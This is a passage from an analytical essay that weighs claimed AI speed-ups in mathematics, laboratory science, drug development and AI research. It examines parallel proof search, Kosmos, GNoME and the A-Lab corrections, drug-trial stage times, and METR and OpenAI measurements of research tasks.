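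Somebody running the attempts in sequence would stop at the first success, which takes about 32 attempts, or 95 hours, on average. The parallel search is therefore about 32 times faster rather than 99, and it uses all 297 agent-hours, roughly three times as many as the sequential search.

Ten thousand attempts would make success almost certain, but they would still take three hours. In practice attempts vary in length, so running more of them makes an unusually quick one more likely. Astra's six successes on problem 74 took between 5 and 19 hours, so starting all six together would have produced a proof after five hours. More attempts might have found a faster route, but none could be faster than the shortest route the model can find.

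### Why real attempts fail together

The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose a model's average success rate over 100 problems is 3%. If it has a 3% chance on each problem, it should solve about 95 of them with 99 attempts at each. If it always solves three and never solves the other 97, it still solves only three with the same number of attempts. Epoch AI's results look more like the second case, since Astra solved some conjectures every time and never solved most of the others.

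The formula can be far off. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested a program of the same name that has one model write and revise a proof in Lean. The program ran 16 times on each of six Erdős problems, and a single attempt succeeded 68.75% of the time on average. From that figure, the formula predicts a success rate of 96.9% for three attempts and over 99.9% for ten. The actual rates were 79.7% and 83.3%, the latter equal to five problems out of six. On the remaining problem, number 125, Lean ran out of time in all 16 runs, and more runs with the same software would probably have failed too.

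OpenAI's prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture includes instructions meant to stop copies of the model from all pursuing the same idea. The coordinating agent must keep most agents unaware of the favoured approach in the early rounds, keep a list of the mathematical ideas in use, and redirect agents if too many choose the same one.

Even independent attempts bring diminishing returns. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) rates solutions on the Elo scale used in chess. It proves that keeping the best of many independent attempts raises the rating in proportion to the logarithm of the computing used, so each doubling of the number of attempts adds about the same number of points. Long single runs eventually do no better than this, and often do worse, so larger budgets favour more parallel sessions.

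### What sets the minimum time

For agents that divide a task, *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines elapsed time and cost with two formulas:

T = max over all paths p of Σ t(o), summed over the steps o on p

C = Σ c(o), summed over all steps

Here t(o) is the time step o takes, c(o) is its cost, and a path is a chain of dependent steps. T is therefore the length of the critical path, the chain that takes the longest. Speeding up a step outside that path doesn't reduce T, but every step adds to the total cost.

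A proof that needs 630,000 output tokens would take one agent 12,600 seconds, or three and a half hours, at 50 tokens per second. That token count is about the average h1 used with a small model, Gemini 3 Flash, on 51 problems from an undergraduate competition. Suppose the first fifth of the tokens goes into a plan, the next three fifths into proving lemmas (smaller results that the main proof uses) and the last fifth into assembling the proof. This example assumes that the lemmas don't depend on each other and leaves out the time for reading and for running Lean.

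| Set-up | Agents | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| No division of the work | 1 | 210 minutes |
| Seven equal lemmas | 7 | 102 minutes |
| Seven lemmas, one of them with half the lemma work | 7 | 147 minutes |
| Lemmas divided without limit | any number | more than 84 minutes |
| Seven equal lemmas, tokens ten times faster | 7 | about 10 minutes |
| The same, with half as many tokens | 7 | about 5 minutes |
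| No division, tokens ten times faster, half as many tokens | 1 | about 10 minutes |

In this example, dividing the work among any number of agents still takes at least 84 minutes, while faster and more concise reasoning lets a single agent finish in about ten minutes. Real proofs may divide better or worse. *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out a further difficulty: agents discover the steps as they go. The coordinator can hand out only the work that is ready at that moment, and it may not know in advance which lemmas the proof needs.

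There is good evidence that AI can reason more efficiently. On those 51 problems, an older program called AxProverBase used almost 6 million output tokens per problem with the same model, over nine times as many as h1, and still failed. It rewrote the whole proof after each round of errors, while h1 edits the faulty part. Newer models also help. With h1, Gemini 3.1 Pro needed 2,005 minutes in total for the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5.6 Sol needed 285 minutes, or 160 (27 per problem) when it summarized its work less often. That made a single agent 7 to 13 times faster. But these are competition problems with known solutions, and some of the difference may come from how fast the providers run their models.

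Sharing partial results early can also save time. If one agent proves a lemma or shows that it is false, the others can stop working on it. But OpenAI's prompt has agents develop their own ideas before exchanging them, because early sharing could lead them all to pursue the same failed approach. The best time to share probably depends on whether a problem mainly needs labour or a new idea.

If models generated tokens faster, other delays would matter more. *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (2026) calculates the length of each parallel round as the time taken by its slowest model call, plus up to five minutes for each checking step that follows. Ten rounds with one five-minute check each would take 50 minutes even if the models answered instantly. Checking a file in Lean can take longer than five minutes, and h1 allows up to 20.

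### One longer attempt or three at once

Moalla and colleagues also asked whether money is better spent on one long attempt or on several. The h1 program keeps a single model working on a proof. After a set number of turns or a failed submission, it summarizes what worked and what didn't, and the model continues from there until Lean accepts the proof or the budget runs out.

On the five Erdős problems that h1 could solve, a single attempt with Gemini 3.1 Pro had a success rate of 82.5% at an average cost of $138, including failures. Running three attempts at once and stopping at the first success cost $202 to reach at least the same rate. Repeated attempts reached higher success rates at larger budgets.

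The cheaper method is probably the slower one, though. The three attempts cost $202 in total, or about $67 each, which is about half the cheaper method's $138. If all the attempts spend money at the same rate, running the three at the same time would take roughly half as long and cost 46% more.

AlphaProof Nexus had already solved these problems, so Moalla and colleagues knew that the same model could prove them. Of the 236 targets they selected as open, h1 settled eight (3.4%). Some of its other successes were very slow, including a doctoral-exam-level problem that took a small open model 95 hours of active work.

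Dividing the work helped AI prove one theorem in group theory. Eleven h1 attempts with Claude Opus 4.7 failed after a combined 255 hours and $6,000. The program MerLean used the same model but divided the proof into 32 smaller parts, and it proved the theorem in 3 hours and 12 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol later proved the theorem in h1 without dividing the proof, so a better model can sometimes make dividing the work unnecessary.

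### Elapsed time with up to nine agents

In November 2026, Zarov, Course and colleagues published the most direct test of elapsed time, *Avalon-M1*. They trained a mid-sized model to work as a small company, in which a "CEO" agent can hire up to eight specialists. They compared this team with one agent that had to write as many tokens as the team, and with eight agents that worked separately, after which a copy of the model picked the best answer. All three scored about the same on average over 12 benchmarks, but the team needed about a third of the single agent's time and a little over half the separate agents' time. On hard olympiad-style proofs, the team averaged 48 minutes per problem and the single agent averaged 132.

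Zarov and colleagues calculated these times by replaying the logs at a fixed 50 output tokens per second and adding time for reading and for running tools, so that busy servers wouldn't distort the comparison.

Teams of up to nine agents made the work only about three times faster because, on nearly all the benchmarks, between 26% and 50% of the team's tokens were on the critical path. If the work had been divided perfectly among nine agents, that share would have been 11%. Coordination also took up more of the working time in long training tasks, rising from 12% with one specialist to 30% with eight.

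The separate agents took longer than the team because the final answer had to wait for the slowest of the eight to finish, and then for the copy that read all their work. A search for a Lean proof avoids this wait because it can stop as soon as Lean accepts a proof.

Teams did worst on the shortest tasks. On medical questions that took under three minutes, the team took three times as long as a single agent, mostly because of hiring and planning. In a research test with fixed time limits, teams did worse than one agent at 3 minutes but better at 5, 10 and 20. On engineering tasks that could run for up to 12 hours, teams with two or four specialists overtook the single agent after about 24 minutes, but the team with eight never gained a lasting lead. These figures come from one model, and the delays may shrink as coordination improves. For now, getting started can use up much of the time a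 team would save. *SquidAgent* (2026) also notes that existing parallel systems often miss the expected speed-up and can be slower than one agent.

### How likely minutes are

The strongest argument that AI could solve problems in minutes depends more on better models than on more agents. The cycle double cover proof already took less than an hour. If a newer model did the same work seven times faster, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on the olympiad problems, the proof would take under nine minutes, and faster hardware could shorten that further. More agents would help by trying thousands of open problems at once. Sutherland expects more supposedly hard problems to turn out to have easy solutions, and with enough attempts, some will probably be solved within minutes.

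But that would mean solving some problem in minutes, not a particular one chosen beforehand. Bloom expects AI to solve more conjectures that need only existing theory and a lot of patience, but he thinks these are probably a small share of open problems, and nobody knows in advance which they are. Companies also report mainly their successes, so the fast solutions are a poor guide to how long the next problem will take.

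No published test shows more agents turning hours into minutes on a hard open problem. The 64 agents that proved the cycle double cover conjecture were not compared with a smaller team, and the gain in the Avalon test was about threefold. A problem that needs a long chain of new ideas would probably gain less from extra agents, because each idea depends on the one before. People also give better models harder problems. The cycle double cover proof took an hour in July, Navier–Stokes took 88 hours in September, and the Riemann hypothesis took about six weeks in October and November.

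## Laboratory science: hypotheses in days, experiments at their own pace

A mathematical proof is finished once it has been checked, which a computer can do. In biology and chemistry, an AI usually produces a prediction that somebody still has to test. Cells need days to grow, a ceramic needs hours in a furnace, and a patient in a drug trial may need a year or more of observation. Some of the largest speed-up claims come from these fields, including one of 800 years, but most of them count only the time taken to make the prediction, not the time needed to test it.

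### Google's co-scientist: two days against ten years

In February 2025 Google presented its AI co-scientist, a team of agents that propose, criticize and rank scientific hypotheses. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London gave it a question that their laboratories had already answered in unpublished work.

The question concerns phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs that spread in a similar way, but as The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?* explains, these contain instructions only for heads. A head without a tail can't enter a cell, yet cf-PICIs turn up in many species of bacteria. In 2015, Penadés's group began exploring how they work. By 2024, its experiments had shown that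 the heads attach to tails from a variety of phages. Because different tails fit different bacteria, the DNA can reach many species.

*AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, the paper by Penadés and his colleagues on the test, reports that the co-scientist took two days and ranked this explanation first. Ten years divided by two days gives a speed-up of about 1,800. Costa gives a shorter baseline in Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), where he says the results that the AI matched "took us several years to reach". If that means three to five years, the ratio falls to between about 550 and 900. Both baselines include the time spent on experiments that proved the mechanism, but the two days do not. The researchers said they would still have needed experiments if they had had the AI from the start, according to Live Science's *Google's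 AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*.

The AI also had part of the answer, because the researchers gave it a paper their group had published in 2023 on how a family of these elements "steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". According to Horizons, it could not have had access to the new result, which the group had withheld while a patent was pending. In 2023 the group thought a head could take a tail only from a phage infecting the same cell. They later discovered that heads also pick up tails floating outside the cell. The AI therefore had to drop one restriction, which it may never have detected. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés said.

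A fairer baseline is the one or two years between the 2023 paper and the confirmed answer, because the co-scientist was given that paper and could not have been given it in 2015. The ratio is then between roughly 180 and 370, though the human time still includes experiments and the co-scientist's does not.

The group already knew the right answer, so the rest of the list may be more useful to them. Penadés and his colleagues examined the five highest-ranked hypotheses and report that some opened new lines of research in their laboratories. Scientists have also tested the co-scientist's suggestions on questions whose answers nobody knew. Existing drugs that it proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, inhibited cancer cells in laboratory dishes, though scientists chose which of its suggestions to test. Drugs aimed at targets it proposed for liver scarring reduced scarring in lab-grown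 liver tissue. These results are better evidence that the system is useful, but many drugs that work in a dish fail in patients.

### Kosmos: six months of work in 12 hours

Kosmos, a system from the San Francisco company Edison Scientific, analyses data that scientists have already collected. A scientist supplies a dataset and a broad objective. In each cycle, Kosmos starts up to ten agents, some to analyse the data and others to search the literature. It adds their findings to a shared store, which the company calls a world model, and uses it to choose the next tasks. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that in a run of up to 12 hours, the agents read about 1,500 papers and execute 42,000 lines of code on average.

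The claim that it does six months of work in a day comes from seven estimates. The company asked academic groups how long they would have needed to reach the findings of a 20-cycle run, and their answers averaged 6.14 months. The standard deviation was 2.49 months, so even if these groups were typical, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about four to eight months. The groups were also working with the company on the project, and none of them repeated the work by hand.

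Mitchener and colleagues made a second estimate by counting tasks. They allowed 15 minutes for each of the 1,500 papers read in an average run and two hours for each of the 166 data analyses. This gives 375 hours of reading and 332 hours of analysis, or about 4.1 months at 174 working hours a month. More than half of that is reading, and few researchers would read that many papers in full for one project. If a person with good judgement could manage with a tenth of them, the total would fall to about two months.

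At 174 hours a month, the 6.14 months come to about 1,070 hours, or 89 times the length of a 12-hour run. Ten agents working for all 12 hours would use 120 agent-hours, so the ratio of human hours to agent-hours is at least 9. The groups' estimates only about doubled between cycle 5 and cycle 20, so the last 15 cycles added only roughly as much as the first five. The groups also considered more findings valuable in longer runs.

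The company had scientists check 102 statements from three reports. The scientists tried to reproduce each one with their own analysis or find support in the literature, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They judged 79.4% of the statements accurate, but the share depended on the type of statement:

| Type of statement | Share judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
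| Claims from the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretations combining the two | 57.9% |

The interpretations matter most, because any discovery would appear there, and about two in five were wrong. That estimate is rough, because the percentages imply there were only 19 interpretations. A scientist who receives a report doesn't know which statements are wrong, and the 12 hours don't include the time needed to find out.

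One of the seven discoveries in the paper shows both what Kosmos can do and the lab work that its running time leaves out. Scientists had cooled the brains of mice by activating certain nerve cells, which protected the animals from brain injury, and had measured the chemicals in the brains of 17 mice. Kosmos concluded from these measurements that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA to save energy. The scientists had reached the same conclusion in work they had not yet published. The two analyses agreed almost perfectly on how much the main chemicals had changed, as two correct calculations from the same data should.

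Kosmos also concluded that the brains were not making these building blocks from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues say this conclusion isn't definitive, because the data showed only the amount of each chemical at one moment, not how fast the brain was producing it. More agents or a longer run would not have helped, because settling the question required a new experiment with more mice.

Of the other discoveries, two more reproduced findings that people had already made, and four added something new to the literature. One of the four is statistical evidence that high levels of one protein in the blood may reduce scarring of the heart. This could suggest a treatment, but the 12 hours of work did not include testing one.

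### GNoME's 800 years

The largest number of years claimed comes from materials science. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that GNoME, a program that predicts which crystals are stable, had found 2.2 million new ones. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) called this "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge".

The 800-year figure is extrapolated from the previous decade, when researchers found 28,000 stable materials, or 2,800 a year. At that rate, finding 2.2 million would take 786 years. Merchant and Cubuk write that computational approaches helped to find the 28,000, although a newspaper report reproduced by Today in the Markets describes the 800 years as experimentally acquired knowledge. Laboratories had only ever contributed about 20,000 stable crystals, and computer predictions had raised the total to 48,000. The comparison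 is therefore mostly between a new way of predicting crystals and an older one.

The number of years also depends on which crystals one counts:

| What is counted | Number | Time at 2,800 a year |
|---|---|---|
| All crystals GNoME predicted to be stable | 2.2 million | about 790 years |
| The most stable, which DeepMind recommended for synthesis | 380,000 | about 136 years |
| Those that outside laboratories had made | 736 | about 3 months |

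Even the last row overstates GNoME's role in discovery. The laboratories made those 736 crystals independently of GNoME, and DeepMind found them afterwards by searching the literature. The crystals are still good evidence that some of the predictions are right.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, two experienced materials chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), looked for compounds that were new, credible and useful, and found "scant evidence" of any. They picked ten entries at random from the list of about 380,000 and matched every one to a known crystal structure. Most were close variations on known compounds, though in one case the chemists were impressed that the program had found a new composition. Nearly 42,000 entries, or 11% of the list, contained highly radioactive elements such as actinium, which is so scarce that a ton of uranium ore yields less than a milligram.

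Cheetham and Seshadri also found a systematic fault in GNoME's predictions. Atoms of chemically similar metals usually mix at random over the same positions in a crystal. GNoME's calculations model the crystal at absolute zero, where the lowest-energy arrangement has each metal in its own positions. The program therefore counts the ordered arrangement as a new crystal, although a chemist who heated the ingredients would probably get the known disordered material.

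DeepMind replied that it stood by "all claims" in its paper, according to Silicon Republic. This does little to answer the chemists, who mostly accepted the calculations but disputed what they meant. In *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the author knows of no new material that has come out of GNoME. The post adds that DeepMind has started hiring for automated laboratories in London, which suggests the company also wants more experiments.

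### The A-Lab's 17 days

On the day DeepMind announced GNoME, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described the A-Lab, a laboratory that could make predicted materials without human help. AI models propose a recipe based on similar ones in the literature, and robots weigh and mix the powders and heat them in a furnace. The robots then take an X-ray diffraction pattern, which shows how the atoms in the product are arranged, and other models interpret it. If less than half of the product is the intended material, the system tries another recipe.

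Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that the A-Lab made 41 of the 58 novel compounds it attempted in 17 days of continuous work. Dairaghi (2026), in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, quoted the MIT materials scientist Basita Das as saying that a chemist can produce "one material, two materials in five years". If we use that pace as a human baseline, one chemist would take about 100 to 200 years to make 41 materials, and the A-Lab would be at least 2,000 times faster.

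That comparison requires the materials to be new. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the A-Lab's products one by one and concluded that none was new. They found that the software had misidentified most of them, often mistaking a mixture of known substances for the target. Two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds, a problem Cheetham and Seshadri also found in GNoME. Some others were real but already in the literature.

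Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab team, answered that the aim had been to "demonstrate what an autonomous laboratory can achieve". He also concedes in VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* that a human can interpret the X-ray patterns better. Szymanski and colleagues published an *Author Correction* in January 2026, more than two years after the original paper, saying they had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". This is hard to reconcile with the original paper, which had "novel materials" in its title and said that, to the best of the team's knowledge, nobody had reported making 52 of the 58 targets.

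| | Original paper, 2023 | Corrected paper, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets made | 41 of 58 (71%) | 36 of 57 (63%) |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |
| Description of the materials | novel | new to the platform |

The team dropped one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, and four more because their X-ray patterns were inconclusive. Reviewers checked the new analysis. The corrected paper, now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, counts a partly disordered version of the target as a success, but Leeman and colleagues would still call many of these mislabeled known materials.

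The robot still made about two compounds a day, many of them in impure samples, from recipes it had worked out itself. That is useful, but Das's five years are the wrong baseline, because a chemist can look up how to make a known compound and may need only a few days. OpenAI's October 2025 claim about Erdős problems had the same weakness.

Projects that follow a prediction through to a new material have produced much smaller numbers. Dairaghi describes a project, led by Joseph Montoya of the Toyota Research Institute, that used AI to screen possible compounds of oxygen and two other elements. Screening cost about $2.50 in electricity for each compound identified. The team chose six candidates to pursue and reported one new crystal, made of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen. A year later, a group led from Singapore searched the same class of compounds and found two. The A-Lab's team has changed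 its system to flag unclear X-ray results for a person to review, which should make it more reliable and somewhat slower.

### Lila's catalysts in four months

Lila Sciences, an American company founded in 2023, also combines AI with an automated laboratory. It looked for a catalyst to replace iridium, one of the scarcest metals on Earth, in machines that split water to make hydrogen. In IBM's *The scientific sprint*, Lila's head, Geoffrey von Maltzahn, says the platform found new catalysts in four months. By his account, experts had estimated that conventional methods would take a decade, which would make the platform 30 times as fast.

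Other accounts give a much vaguer baseline. A New York Times report quoted in Hot Air's *A Startup Has Created a Lab Where AI Runs Its Own Experiments* (2025) also gives four months but says such work "might take years". If that means three years, the ratio is 9. The report also says two scientists worked with the AI, running experiments and refining the request. Latitude Media's *This superintelligence platform just raised $200m in seed funding* says the discovery came within a couple of months of the laboratory starting up.

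Unlike GNoME's 800 years, Lila's four months included real experiments. A speedup of 9 to 30 times is believable for this kind of search, because the laboratory can make and test many compositions at once. But a catalyst also has to last, and operators expect the machines that use it to run for tens of thousands of hours. Although engineers can speed up wear somewhat, a good result after a week doesn't prove that a material will survive for years.

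John Gregoire, who runs physical sciences at Lila, told Latitude Media it "remains to be seen" whether the catalyst is worth more than what the AI learned by finding it. By September 2025 the company had raised another $235 million but had not commercialized any product, according to Energy Connects' *Investors Bet $235 Million on Bringing AI to Scientific Research*. So the four months cover the search for a catalyst, and most of the work needed to get from there to a working hydrogen plant remained.

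### Proteins: from AlphaFold to GPT-6

The figure cited for AlphaFold is even larger than GNoME's. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind often says that the program did a billion years of PhD work in one year. He assumes that a doctoral student needs about five years to determine the structure of one protein, and multiplies by 200 million proteins. However, laboratories had determined roughly 200,000 structures in the half century before AlphaFold's large 2022 release. At that average pace, 200 million would take 50,000 years.

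AlphaFold's results have held up much better than GNoME's. In a blind competition before its release, it predicted structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as the measurements. Biologists now use it routinely, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. But when Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with new experimental data in 2023, they concluded that the predictions are valuable hypotheses that speed up experiments but don't replace them.

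Predicting the shape of a natural protein is also different from designing a new one that does something useful. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, which describes an earlier model built specifically for proteins, says computer-only tests of such models are "often of limited value" because a better score may not mean a more useful protein.

In November 2026, OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which reports laboratory tests of proteins designed with its general-purpose models. The models used reasoning and code to do work normally done by specialized biology programs, though such programs still helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to a UA.News summary of a report in Nature.

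An 11% success rate is useful when testing is cheap. If every design had the same independent chance of binding, a laboratory that tested 20 would have a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. However, some targets are much harder than others.

The 11% success rate doesn't show how much faster the work was, because that depends on how long the same designs would have taken by another method. The natural comparison is with specialized programs, which had already made protein design much faster than chemists' trial and error. The GPT-6 result shows that a general model can also do a good part of the work. To become a medicine, a protein must bind strongly to the right target without binding to others, and then be safe and effective in people.

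### What instant discovery would save in a drug program

*How to improve R&D productivity* (2010) gives widely used estimates of how long each stage of a drug program takes. Steven Paul and colleagues, most of them at the drug company Eli Lilly, count from when scientists have chosen a biological target, such as a protein involved in a disease.

| Stage | Years | Share of projects that pass |
|---|---|---|
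| Finding and refining a compound | 4.5 | 51% |
| Safety tests before human trials | 1.0 | 69% |
| Phase I: safety in a small group of people | 1.5 | 54% |
| Phase II: first real test of whether it works | 2.5 | 34% |
| Phase III: large trials | 2.5 | 70% |
| Regulatory review and launch | 1.5 | 91% |
| Total | 13.5 | about 4% |

AI has made the most progress in the first stage, which takes a third of the program's time. If AI made that stage ten times faster and changed nothing else, the program would take 9.45 years, a speed-up of about 1.4 times. If the first stage took no time, the program would still take nine years, a speed-up of exactly 1.5 times. By Amdahl's law, the remaining stages limit the total speed-up, so a thousand agents that found the compound in a minute would make the program only slightly shorter than a few agents that found it in a month.

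To be ten times faster, the whole program would have to finish in 1.35 years, less than Paul and colleagues allow for phase I alone. The three trial phases together take 6.5 years, so even if AI reduced every other stage to nothing, including the regulator's review, the program would be only about twice as fast.

One example is Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, which predates today's AI. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and within about two days Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on the sequence for their vaccine. American regulators authorized the vaccine on 18 December, 11 months later. Designing it took less than 1% of that time, so an AI that did it instantly would have saved about two days. The design was quick partly because researchers had already spent years on related viruses and on the vaccine technology.

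### Better candidates, automated laboratories and parallel experiments

The same example also suggests that testing can go faster, because 11 months is far less than the eight years the table gives for trials and review. Moderna's vaccine worked very well, governments paid for factories before the results were in, and the disease was so common that the trial soon had enough cases. Amodei argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* that trials are slow largely because most drugs work only a little, and that AI would find better ones.

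Trial statistics support the first part of this argument. The number of patients needed to detect an effect is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. A company can recruit 250 people much faster than 1,000, but it can't shorten the time the disease takes to change. The main trial of the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, for instance, followed patients for 18 months because the disease progresses slowly and a difference takes time to show.

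Better candidates would also fail less often. At the rates in the table, about 12% of the drugs that enter phase I reach the market, so companies test eight or nine for every success. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024), a first count for drugs discovered with AI, found that 80–90% passed phase I but only about 40% passed phase II. These figures come from a small number of drugs. If pass rates of 85% and 40% held up and the later stages stayed the same, about 22% would reach the market, or one in four or five.

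That would nearly double the number of new medicines from the same number of trials. It wouldn't bring any particular medicine to patients sooner, because companies already test their candidates in parallel and each successful one still has to go through every phase. Drugs fail most often in Phase II, usually because they don't work well enough, and the AI-discovered drugs did little better than others in that phase.

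Automated laboratories can do more for the stages before human trials. The corrected A-Lab paper of 2026 gives enough detail to estimate how much. The lab kept each sample at high temperature for four hours, so a single furnace heating one sample at a time would have needed 59 days for the 353 recipes. The A-Lab had four furnaces and robots that worked through the night, and it finished the whole process in 17 days. It tried about six recipes per target, which takes about 25 hours of heating even if each recipe has to wait for the previous one. With enough furnaces and robots, the lab could therefore have finished most of the 57 targets within a few days.

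This is a large saving, but a four-hour reaction still takes four hours, even with a hundred furnaces. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that the A-Lab should have heated its samples for longer, because many still contained by-products. More tests also mean more results to interpret. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* attributes the A-Lab's speed partly to the supercomputers it can draw on, so another laboratory with the same robots might not match that speed.

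Specialists in 2026 still see experiments as the main constraint. Coley (2026), in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, says AI has sped up the design of molecules but that the bottleneck "is not a lack of ideas". Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, point to scarce data and the difficulty of making materials, and think AI will succeed in materials discovery only when combined with deep chemical knowledge. Automated laboratories could supply some of the missing data because they record failed experiments, which chemists rarely publish. The A-Lab's corrected results, for example, include about 250 recipes that didn't work.

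Suppose AI finds a drug compound instantly, automated laboratories halve the time for safety tests, stronger drugs shorten the trials by a third, and regulators take half as long. The 13.5 years of drug development would then shrink to about 5.6, a speed-up of 2.4 times. These cuts are hypothetical, and a very effective drug for a fast-moving disease could be developed much faster, as the COVID-19 vaccines were. But trials in people take up more than four of the remaining 5.6 years, and adding agents would do little to shorten them.

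## From faster tasks to faster science: measured research work and forecasts

AI research has few of the long waits of a drug trial because its experiments run on computers. The people who do the research also build the agents that speed it up. If faster tasks lead to faster progress in any experimental field, they should do so in AI research first. Companies and outside groups have also measured more in this field than in any other.

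Three sets of results from November 2026 seem to conflict. OpenAI's agents completed just under half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours. Epoch AI tried six models on its own work and found that none did any task as well as Epoch expects of its staff.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

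OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update of 18 November subtitled *The jagged frontier*, covers tasks that the company's researchers handed to coding agents during their normal work. OpenAI estimated how long each task would have taken a person and how often the agents finished it on their own:

| Human time the task would take | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
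| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives rates of 72% for answering technical questions, 29% for building the environments in which models train, and 25%, the lowest, for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

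Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and their choices may have changed as the models got better. The rise in the table since March would overstate the models' improvement if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at, and understate it if they chose more ambitious ones. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks also needed at least one human intervention over the six months before OpenAI's September announcement, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

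By October OpenAI was running 5.7 eight-hour agent-workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5 in May, and the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. These figures measure how much AI the researchers use, and a survey of 101 of them gives a better idea of how much it helps. OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team with agents and 60% of its people does as much as the full team without agents, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate assumes that a team's output is proportional to its size, and it relies on the researchers' opinions.

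### How METR arrives at 27 hours

METR times skilled people on a task and then runs AI models on the same task. It fits a curve to each model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by Kwa, West and colleagues at METR (2025), introduced the measure and reported that the best model of the time had a horizon of about an hour and that horizons were doubling about every seven months.

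The test soon became too easy for the best models because most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) mentions an estimate for one model that ranged from 5 to 66 hours.

METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimization tasks.

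The doubling time is more reliable than the 27-hour horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including tasks that some people failed to finish. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if METR's testers were unusually slow or fast, so the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

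Ordinary work also differs from METR's tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences for the original set. A program could score every task, none involved other agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalized a mistake heavily. Witkin concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about AI's wider effects. He is right that the horizon doesn't carry over to tasks without checkable answers, but his conclusion goes too far because many useful tasks have them.

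Some of METR's newer tests depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### How all three results can be true

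Epoch AI's test used the strictest pass mark. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the six models did tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and people graded the results by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but neither met the staff standard on any task. An employer would send back a report that has the right data but buries its main finding. The models also tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did meet a lower standard, matching an outside contractor at analysing a data center.

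We can compare OpenAI's rates with METR's result by converting them into a time horizon. A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through OpenAI's two October figures, crosses 50% at about 2 hours and 15 minutes, a twelfth of METR's 27 hours.

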